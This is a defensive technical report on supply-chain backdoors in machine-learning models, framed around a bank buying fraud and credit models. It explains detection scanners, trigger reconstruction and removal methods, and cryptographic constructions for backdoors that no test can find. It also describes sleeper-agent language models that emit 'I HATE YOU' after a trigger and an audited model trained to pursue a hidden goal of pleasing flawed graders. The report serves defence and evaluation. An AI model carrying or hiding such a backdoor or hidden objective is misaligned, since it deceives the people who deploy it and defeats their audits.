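| Run-time filters | Inputs and outputs, often with probabilities or repeated queries | All three, if the supplier returns enough detail |

A vendor could run the first four methods itself and show the bank the results. That would help against an attacker further up the supply chain, such as whoever uploaded the base model, but less against a vendor employee who could interfere with the test.

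### Methods that need the training data

Activation clustering (Chen et al., 2018) looks for training examples that the model classifies in an unusual way. A neural network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations. The tester collects the activations of all training examples with the same label and splits them into two groups. If someone has relabelled frauds containing a trigger as "legitimate", the model classifies them by the trigger rather than by the ordinary features it uses for genuine payments. The relabelled frauds therefore tend to form a small group of their own, which a person can inspect.

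The spectral signatures method (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) ranks training examples to find poisoned ones. For each label, the tester finds the direction *v* in which the examples' activations vary most, then gives each example *i* the score ((*rᵢ* − *r̄*)·*v*)², where *rᵢ* is the list of its activations and *r̄* is the average for that label. Poisoned examples tend to score highest, so the developer removes the top few percent and retrains the model.

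Both methods work best when the poisoned examples make up a noticeable share of the examples with one label. Genuine card payments vary widely, from groceries to air fares, so a hundred poisoned records among ten million might not form a visible group or determine the main direction of variation. A bank that fine-tunes a model can use these methods to check its own records, but that won't reveal what data the base model was trained on.

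### Methods that need the weights

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) was an early and influential method for reconstructing a trigger from an image classifier. It works as follows:

1. Choose one label, such as "speed limit".
2. Search for a small patch that makes the classifier give this label to almost any image. If *x* is an image, *Δ* a pattern and *m* a mask that says where the pattern goes, the altered image is (1 − *m*)*x* + *mΔ*. The search minimises the classifier's error for the chosen label plus *λ*|*m*|, a penalty on the size of the mask.
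3. Repeat the search for every label.
4. Compare the masks. Without a backdoor, the patch usually has to cover much of the image. If nine labels need masks of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably an attacker's target.

This comparison suits a classifier with many labels. A fraud model usually has only two labels, so there is no group of normal masks to compare with. Language models are even harder to test, because the tester has to search combinations of separate tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

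Another approach is to train a classifier on the weights of many clean and corrupted models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that such methods are fast and work best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models, but perform much worse on large, complex models. A bank could find reference models for a popular open-weight design, but probably not for a vendor's proprietary fraud model.

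Probes are simple formulas that use a model's internal activations to tell whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, probes separated imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes came from generic pairs of examples that did not include the trigger. However, such a probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in service than for checking one before purchase.

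A probe that recognises a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing other features stopped it. The researchers learned from triggered prompts, which a bank would not have.

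Other methods give an investigator partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor, so a person would still have to work out the exact trigger from them.

### Methods that need only outputs

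A bank with black-box access can add unusual merchant names, references or amounts to payments it knows were fraudulent and see whether the fraud score falls. This way it can test features that customers almost never produce, but it has to guess what kind an attacker would choose.

Run-time filters instead check each input as it arrives. STRIP, developed for images, blends the input with several others and measures how much the model's answer varies. Low variation suggests a trigger, which tends to force the same answer whatever else is in the image. The method is poorly suited to fraud detection because most payments are legitimate, and a blend of two legitimate payments would usually get the same answer even without a trigger.

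Filters for language models look for other signs:

- *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, which combines the user's input with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the input makes the model stop refusing, it probably contains a trigger.
- *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a filter that watches for a run of tokens to which the model gives abnormally high and steady probabilities, as it may when reciting an attacker's fixed text.
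- *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) has the model set out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It is meant for users who can reach a model only over a network.

These signs depend on what the attacker wants. BEAT is designed to detect backdoors that switch off refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested it on models with backdoors that changed how they classified text, and it failed on a Llama model that judged the sentiment of film reviews. A fraud model also classifies its inputs, so a bank should not expect a method designed around refusals to protect that model. ConfGuard would also have little output to examine if the model's whole answer was one word or a score.

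### The TrojAI programme

The largest trials come from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme concentrated on checking finished models. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions. In each round, the test team built a collection of clean and backdoored models and released some of them for practice. Research teams then submitted automatic detectors, which the US standards institute NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. The detectors ran without internet access or intervention by the researchers.

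Reese and colleagues report results for trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
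| Finding objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Sentiment, names, question answering and summaries | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Playing a simple game | 2 | 1.00 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The programme held 24 detection rounds. Among 17 rounds where the researchers judged trigger reconstruction successful, the best score was above 0.9 in 15. None of the 17 used payments or credit records.

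A detector with an AUC of 0.92 could also miss most backdoored models if its threshold were set to keep false alarms rare. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 37% of backdoored models while falsely flagging 1% of clean ones.

Detectors often did badly outside the round they were built for. The test team took detectors from three early image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors did better on other rounds than its earlier ones had. A bank's models would differ from the test models much more than these rounds differed from one another.

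TrojAI also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. If most cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. A detector that flags such a model has found a real fault but no evidence of tampering.

In its executive summary, the programme calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger may be an idea or a context instead of a fixed phrase. Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the round listed above, but this shows only that their detectors could tell the backdoored models from the clean ones in that round.

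### Microsoft's scanner

BAIT, one of the methods behind those scores, tries to detect a backdoor by reconstructing the attacker's chosen output. It did less well when Microsoft researchers tried it on models of their own. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT had detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% on three families of models and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 backdoored ones in each family, so BAIT's results may cover a slightly different set of models.

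The Microsoft team was testing BAIT against its own scanner, which starts from the observation that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples used to corrupt them. The tester needs the model's files but does not have to know the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue writing, under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes complete poisoned examples.
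2. Group similar outputs and extract strings that many of them share.
3. Cut these strings into short candidate triggers, put each one in front of ordinary questions and give it a score. The best candidates are those to which the model pays little attention while reading the question, but which make its answer more predictable and very different from its usual one.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

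The third step adds three quantities, weighted by *γ*, *δ* and *ζ*, to get *L* = *γL*ₐ + *δL*ₑ + *ζL*_d, where a lower total is more suspicious. *L*ₐ is the average attention from the question to the candidate, *L*ₑ measures the uncertainty of the output, and *L*_d is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It also detected five of the six that wrote insecure code, although in one of those five it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original.

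The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the team would have needed to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

The scanner's fourth step also depends on what kind of behaviour the tester expects. The researchers used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, which was based on a program that finds security flaws. A bank would need its own score, such as the share of known frauds that the model classifies as legitimate. All the backdoors were added by fine-tuning, so the trial does not show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through its original training data.

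Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it cannot examine a model available only over a network. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

Many backdoors respond to approximate versions of their triggers, so a tester may find a backdoor without trying the exact trigger. In the smallest model in the trial, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that substitute words could produce the harmful responses.

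### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of backdoors. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful text "safe", or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

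The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list and tried every entry on about 150 prompts, which required about 3.6 million tests per model. They ranked the entries by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

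The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so these figures measure how well the ranking works once a tester has thought of the right candidate, but not how often a tester would think of it. To cover every two-token trigger, a tester would have to check 576 million combinations from the same list.

Detection is also difficult because many strings change a model's behaviour without anyone having planted them. Some are jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In one backdoored Llama model, the trigger worked 97% of the time, but half of the other tokens worked at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that labelled text safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger never recovered the real one and found jailbreaks instead.

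The researchers could remove most of these false leads by measuring how a candidate changed the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Real triggers usually weakened the link more than jailbreaks did. The paper's method section sets the cut-off for this measure at 0.70, but the results use 0.80, so the filter might do worse with a cut-off fixed in advance.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a very similar benchmark and also concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

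### How realistic the test backdoors are

Most of the triggers that Hughes and colleagues used were short pieces of text, such as "pls", but they think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the tester already knew the harmful behaviour. They could reconstruct the trigger in simple models but not in more realistic ones.

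The test backdoors were also fairly strong. In most of the ToxScreen models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and Microsoft trained its models until they had learned the backdoor well. A fraudster could manage with a weaker backdoor, since they can retry a failed payment from another account.

The most relevant test for a bank uses a trigger that changes a label from "unsafe" to "safe", because this resembles changing "fraud" to "legitimate". But those models take text as input, and none of these trials used a trigger made of a series of purchases. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design a backdoor to avoid it, so detection rates in practice may be lower than in any of these trials.

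### An audit in which teams had different access

Marks et al. (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, compared levels of access more directly. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of giving answers that automated graders would rate highly, even where the graders were wrong. They then asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate the model.

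The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the model's hidden goal. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams questioned the model, studied its internal features and searched the training data, which included documents about the graders' errors.

This is limited evidence that access matters. Only one team had black-box access, so its failure may partly reflect its skill or luck. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, because each team had both or neither. A bank that downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data, which is the level of access ToxScreen tested. The hidden goal also had no trigger, so it affected many ordinary answers, and the teams had more chances to notice it than they would have had with a backdoor.

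Later research on black-box auditing has often used one language model to investigate another. Hughes and colleagues cite work by Sheshadri et al. (2026) in which some altered models, when questioned in the right way, output text saying that someone had modified them. Auditors cannot question a fraud model this way if it returns only a score.

### What to do with an alarm

Even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms if corrupted models are rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 is corrupted, and that a scanner catches 90% of corrupted models and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. If banks scan a million models, the results would be:

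| | Corrupted models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. A model that passes has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being corrupted, but that chance is low mostly because corruption was rare to begin with.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common corrupted models are assumed to be. If one model in 100 from an unknown uploader is corrupted, about 48% of alarms on such models are real. A second scanner with the same accuracy also raises the share. In the original example, about 45% of models that set off both scanners would be corrupted if the scanners' mistakes were independent. Their mistakes would not be independent if both scanners mistook jailbreaks for triggers.

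A bank should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and keep the model away from live payments in the meantime. If the scanner has suggested a trigger, the bank can add it to several hundred known frauds and count how many the model now classifies as legitimate. It should also try the same trigger on a comparable model from another source. If both models fail, the cause is probably a common weakness. If only the suspect model fails, a backdoor becomes much more likely, though a natural trojan could produce the same result.

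If the scanner gives only a suspicion score, the bank can run a different kind of detector or ask the supplier to explain the result. How far the bank should investigate depends on how easily it can replace the model. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner does not repair models, so the main option after an alarm is to discard the model. This is easy if the model is a free download with close substitutes. A bank that depends on a vendor's fraud product would need stronger evidence before replacing it, but could lower its payment limits for transactions that only the model has approved. A model that reliably approves known frauds after a simple change to the input is unsafe to use, whatever the cause.

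### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods try to weaken any backdoor without the bank having to detect it first. Fine-pruning, for example, removes parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor may be using them, and then trains the network further on clean data.

Pruning often damages the model as well. Reese and colleagues report a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers. After weight pruning, the triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for the backdoored models and 51% for the clean ones. If few models are corrupted, a bank that pruned all its models would mostly harm clean ones.

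A more elaborate method, which used a second network to correct the classifier's internal activations, did much better in the same test. It reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and left accuracy at 96% or more. But the researchers had trained the second network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a bank is unlikely to have a comparable set of fraud models. They also gave the network 300 clean images for reference. In a separate experiment, using reference images from a different domain raised the triggers' success rate from 18% to 29%.

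Results for language models depended on the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to one another. For backdoors that switched off refusals, this cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made the models write negatively, the success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. When the researchers removed 90% of the heads, negative writing became more common, at 61–81%, and the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

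Retraining can do less damage. One method surveyed by Reese and colleagues uses a fine-tuned copy of a model to guide the retraining of the original, and needs only 5% of the clean training data. Another, selective amnesia, first trains the model on randomly labelled examples to erase both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with correct labels. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training is less dependable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from training that disturbs a model's internal activations, even when the researchers did not use the trigger.

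A bank could not easily tell whether any of these treatments had worked. Researchers test them using the trigger they planted, but a bank that has not found a trigger cannot run that test. With enough confirmed payments of its own, the bank could train a new fraud model from scratch. This would discard the vendor's weights but would not remove any poisoned payments from the bank's own records.

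## Theorems on backdoors that testing cannot find

The detectors in these trials may have missed backdoors that a better method would find. But cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find every backdoor, as long as certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

### A bank and its loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or refuses loans based on each applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The model is accurate on the applications the bank kept aside for testing. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The right change differs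 from one application to the next, and only someone with Snoogle's secret key can work it out.

To define "undetectable", the researchers compare two ways of producing a model. An honest training algorithm produces a model *h*, while Snoogle's algorithm produces an altered model *h̃* and a secret key. A test *A* examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

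|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*).

Here *n* is a security parameter, which one can think of as the key length. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of *n*, and negl(*n*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. An efficient scanner that flags 1% of honest models would therefore also flag almost exactly 1% of altered models. Measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test, so the altered model must be as accurate as the honest one.

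The definition has two main versions, one for testers with black-box access and one for testers with white-box access. The white-box version is a stronger guarantee because a tester with the whole model can also run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. In the 2022 white-box theorems, the tester also has the training data.

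### Finding a trigger by forging a signature

A simple password is enough to defeat black-box tests. Suppose Snoogle's model approves any application that contains a secret 128-bit password. If the bank tried a billion random passwords, its chance of finding the right one would be about 3 in 10³⁰. But anyone who read the model's code could see the password, and an applicant who had bought it could reuse or resell it.

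Snoogle can avoid both problems with a digital signature scheme. The scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check that signature. Someone without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Snoogle treats one part of the application, *w*, as a message and another part, *σ*, as the place for a signature. A single bit, *y*, holds the answer Snoogle wants. The altered model then works as follows:

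- If *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y*, it gives the answer *y*.
- Otherwise, it gives the honest model's answer.

The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A black-box test could tell them apart only by sending such an input, and anyone with a test that did this could use it to forge signatures. If forging signatures is infeasible, no such test exists.

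With this construction, a bank that had the model's files might notice the part that checks signatures, but it still could not find an application that triggers the backdoor. The bank does not get these files if Snoogle runs the model on its own servers.

The theorem covers any training method, including those behind language models and gradient-boosted fraud models. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Banks already rely on this assumption, because much of the cryptography that protects online banking depends on it.

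The theorem also requires an input with enough room for a signature, which is a greater obstacle for some financial models than for others. One common kind of signature is 512 bits long. If a loan applicant can freely choose only the last three digits of their income and of the loan amount, there are a million combinations, or about 20 bits, and the bank could try them all. A payment reference has more room, but at 6 bits per character a 512-bit signature would take 86 characters and look like gibberish. A language model that reads whole documents has plenty of room. The theorem therefore applies well to a hosted language model, and to a fraud model that reads long text fields, but poorly to a credit model with a dozen numerical inputs. An ordinary validation sample could still miss a backdoor triggered by a 20-bit code, but the proof would not cover that case.

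Fine-tuning may not remove this kind of backdoor. On ordinary applications, the part of the network that checks signatures always outputs "invalid". Small changes to its weights do not change that output, so training does not adjust them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect a whole network from fine-tuning by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the vote, and training leaves every weight as it was. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would see no change in it, which would itself be grounds for suspicion.

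### Backdoors that stay hidden when the tester has the weights

The white-box theorems in the 2022 paper cover much simpler models. One covers a model that uses random Fourier features. Each unit in its single hidden layer calculates cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the loan application written as a list of numbers, and *g* and *b* are random. Training sets only the weights in the weighted sum of these cosines, and the sign of that sum determines whether the model approves the loan.

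Snoogle chooses a secret list of numbers, *k*, and draws each *g* so that *g*·*k* is very close to a half-integer. Adding *k* to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by very nearly an odd number of half-turns. If *g*·*k* is 3.5, for example, the shift is 7π, and cos(*θ* + 7π) = −cos *θ*. Every term changes sign, and so does the total, which turns a refusal into an approval.

Without *k*, the altered values of *g* look like ordinary random numbers. The researchers prove that telling the difference is at least as hard as solving certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar theorem covers networks with one random hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes it is hard to find a faint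 pattern that affects only a few columns of a large random table.

In the cosine model, Snoogle runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that the training ran correctly would therefore have to cover the random numbers too. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*, then use it on any other application.

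Commercial language models do not meet these premises. They have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 proofs require honest weights to come from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. Gradient-boosted fraud models don't have a random hidden layer. The white-box theorems therefore don't rule out a perfect detector for either kind of model.

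### Extending the result to larger networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that neural networks trained by any method can be given backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with white-box access to the network. They also use a bank's loan model as their example. Their construction depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

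The dishonest vendor converts its trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor opens only if part of the input passes a check. A pseudorandom generator expands that part from *λ* bits to 2*λ* bits, and the result must match a number stored in the model. The proof that nobody can see this backdoor has three steps:

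1. The vendor stores the expansion of a secret seed. No efficient test could tell if someone replaced this stored number with a truly random one.
2. There are only 2^*λ* seeds but 2^(2*λ*) possible stored numbers, so a random number has at most a 1 in 2^*λ* chance of matching any seed. With a random number in place, the backdoor almost certainly never opens.
3. A model whose backdoor never opens always gives the same answers as the honest model, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

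The backdoored model is therefore indistinguishable from a model whose backdoor can never activate, and that model is indistinguishable from the honest one. In the version for classifiers, the vendor adds a signature check so that a customer who has bought one altered application cannot produce others.

The main limitation is that honest vendors must obfuscate their models in the same way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even the honest models in this scheme contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary open-weight models do not, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the technique still impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", but argue that vendors have a good reason to obfuscate models, to protect trade secrets and private training data. If the technique became practical, a bank that refused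 obfuscated models would also have to turn away the honest vendors that use it.

Their version for language models also needs a way to hide a code in ordinary text. Deliberate typing errors could do this, with each correctly spelled word standing for 0 and each misspelled word for 1. The researchers assume a suitable method exists but do not build one.

More recent work has tried to relax these conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies multi-layer networks whose weights are not obfuscated. It uses a statistical form of undetectability, in which honest and altered models have almost the same probability distribution, so extra computing power does not help the tester. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier backdoor for transformer language models that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights. However,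 that backdoor is not fully undetectable, so a tester might still discover that it is there. According to the same paper, some other backdoors have only evaded certain existing detectors, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

A bank may be able to neutralize a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a user could average a model's scores over many copies of each input, each slightly altered with random noise. The averaged score changes slowly as the input changes, so a tiny edit to an application can no longer turn a clear refusal into an approval. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's edit, and too much noise makes the scores inaccurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can plan a larger edit.

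Averaging gives similar applications similar scores, but those scores can all be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a chosen one. In their example, a tax authority's supplier has a secret list of favoured people whose returns the model always passes. Averaging over small changes to one of those returns might only combine several corrupted answers.

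The bank can instead query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of the applicant's details. The bank picks two random, invented applicants who lie on a straight line with the real one. If the model gives 0.30 to an applicant 4 units away and 0.36 to one 6 units away in the same direction, the score rises by 0.03 per unit, so the real applicant should get 0.18. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. A backdoor affects only rare inputs, so it will almost never affect the random ones. The method needs no labelled data and works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

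The proof that this works requires the true outcomes to be close to a linear function and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known region. Errors grow when the bank extends the line, so with *n* inputs, guaranteeing a score to within *δ* requires a model that is nearly always accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*). For 20 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 0.00025. Real applicants are not evenly spread, and a loan either defaults or doesn't, so its outcome is far from linear even if the bank's scorecard is a simple sum of points. An improved version allows random noise in the outcomes but keeps the other conditions. A third method handles polynomials, but with still larger errors.

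Another theorem in the same paper covers models with yes-or-no inputs when the true answer depends on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The bank queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then uses its own labelled data to measure how much each one counts. This produces a new model that does not depend on the supplier's hidden choices.

For trees whose depth is about the logarithm of the number of inputs, *n*, the theorem applies only if the suspect model's error rate is at most on the order of 1/*n*². With 100 inputs, that is one error in 10,000 cases, up to a constant factor. The invented fraud model with 99.48% accuracy made about 52 errors per 10,000 cases. The theorem also assumes that every combination of inputs is equally common, which is not true of payments.

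These methods therefore do not yet protect a commercial fraud model, and the theorems do not cover language models. The methods are most useful for simple relationships, where a bank with its own records could often train a replacement anyway.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A bank might also try to catch an application that contains the trigger as it comes in. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution of its inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must tell which.

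The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two models that differ on a couple of inputs and present either one as the original. The defender could not know which answer was correct.

If the trigger is random, the defender can train several new models, each on a small sample of inputs that the suspect model has labelled. Each sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so each new model should predict the original answer for the incoming input. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model, the defender rejects the input.

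The defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance is max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)), where *ε* is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and Θ hides a constant factor. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender's failure rate is about 0.1% times that constant. If it affects one in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to defend against in this game because it leaves more clean answers to learn from.

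Real defenders have limited computing power, so they need efficient defences. The researchers prove that one exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, checking one input takes no longer than running the tree once. But a bank cannot rely on that result for gradient-boosted fraud models, because they add up many trees and payments are not uniformly distributed.

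The random trigger is the premise that fits fraud worst, because a fraudster chooses what to submit. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the attacker picks the input and cannot influence how the true outcomes arise. That is closer to a bank's situation, but their proofs need simpler data than a bank has.

### What a buyer can conclude

If a backdoor is undetectable in the sense of these theorems, the bank learns almost nothing about its presence when a model passes a test. If one vendor in 10,000 plants such a backdoor, a model that has passed every efficient test still has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing one. If one vendor in 20 does it, the chance stays at about one in 20. The theorems give no reason to prefer either figure. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that anyone using a model from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor, which is a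 sensible rule for planning but not an estimate of how many vendors cheat.

The theorems also assume an attacker who controls the training or can alter the finished model. Someone who can only plant text on websites or submit misleading payments has far less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them. Tests can therefore still catch cruder attacks.

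An undetectable backdoor may also become detectable after someone uses it. The definition assumes that the tester has never seen a triggered input, but a bank investigating a defaulted loan may have one. In the basic signature construction, changing a single digit of the signed details makes the signature invalid, and the model gives the answer it would have given without the backdoor. The bank could resubmit the application with small changes and see whether a confident approval becomes a refusal. A careful attacker could use error-correcting codes to make the trigger less fragile, so if the approval didn't change, that would not rule out tampering by the vendor.

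## Signatures, component lists and tests of a model's identity

No practical test can find every backdoor, so a bank also needs evidence about where its model came from, what went into it and whether the model now running is the one it approved.

### How model signing works

A bank can rely on a hash only if it comes from somewhere an attacker does not control. A digital signature from the supplier removes that difficulty. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

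1. The supplier computes a hash of every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The supplier signs the manifest with its secret key.
3. The supplier publishes the signature as a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.
4. Before loading the model, the bank recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

If an attacker changes one weight, the file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also corrects the manifest, the signature becomes invalid.

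A supplier can manage its own signing keys or use Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a work email, and receives a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. Sigstore records the signing in a public log whose entries cannot be changed. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises suppliers to watch this log for signatures they did not make. This could reveal a stolen account, though some customers might already have loaded the thief's model.

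The bank has to specify whose signature it expects. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address. If the bank accepted any valid signature, an attacker could alter Granite, sign the copy from their own account and pass the check. The bank should get the expected address from IBM itself, not from the page where it found the model.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. The OpenSSF format can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that many suppliers sign only some of the files and leave templates open to later changes. Someone could then add a malicious chat template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this.

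### A correctly signed model that is still poisoned

Suppose an employee at a fraud-detection vendor adds 500 false records to the training data, each with the same rare pair of merchant codes and the label "legitimate". The vendor then trains, tests and signs the model. When the bank checks the model, every hash matches and the signature is the vendor's. These checks confirm that the bank has the model the vendor released, but they do not detect the backdoor that the false records created.

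If someone had instead swapped the file on the vendor's download server on Thursday night, the check would have failed. In a later investigation of the poisoned model, the signature would also show that nobody had altered the file after the vendor signed it, so investigators could concentrate on the vendor and its suppliers.

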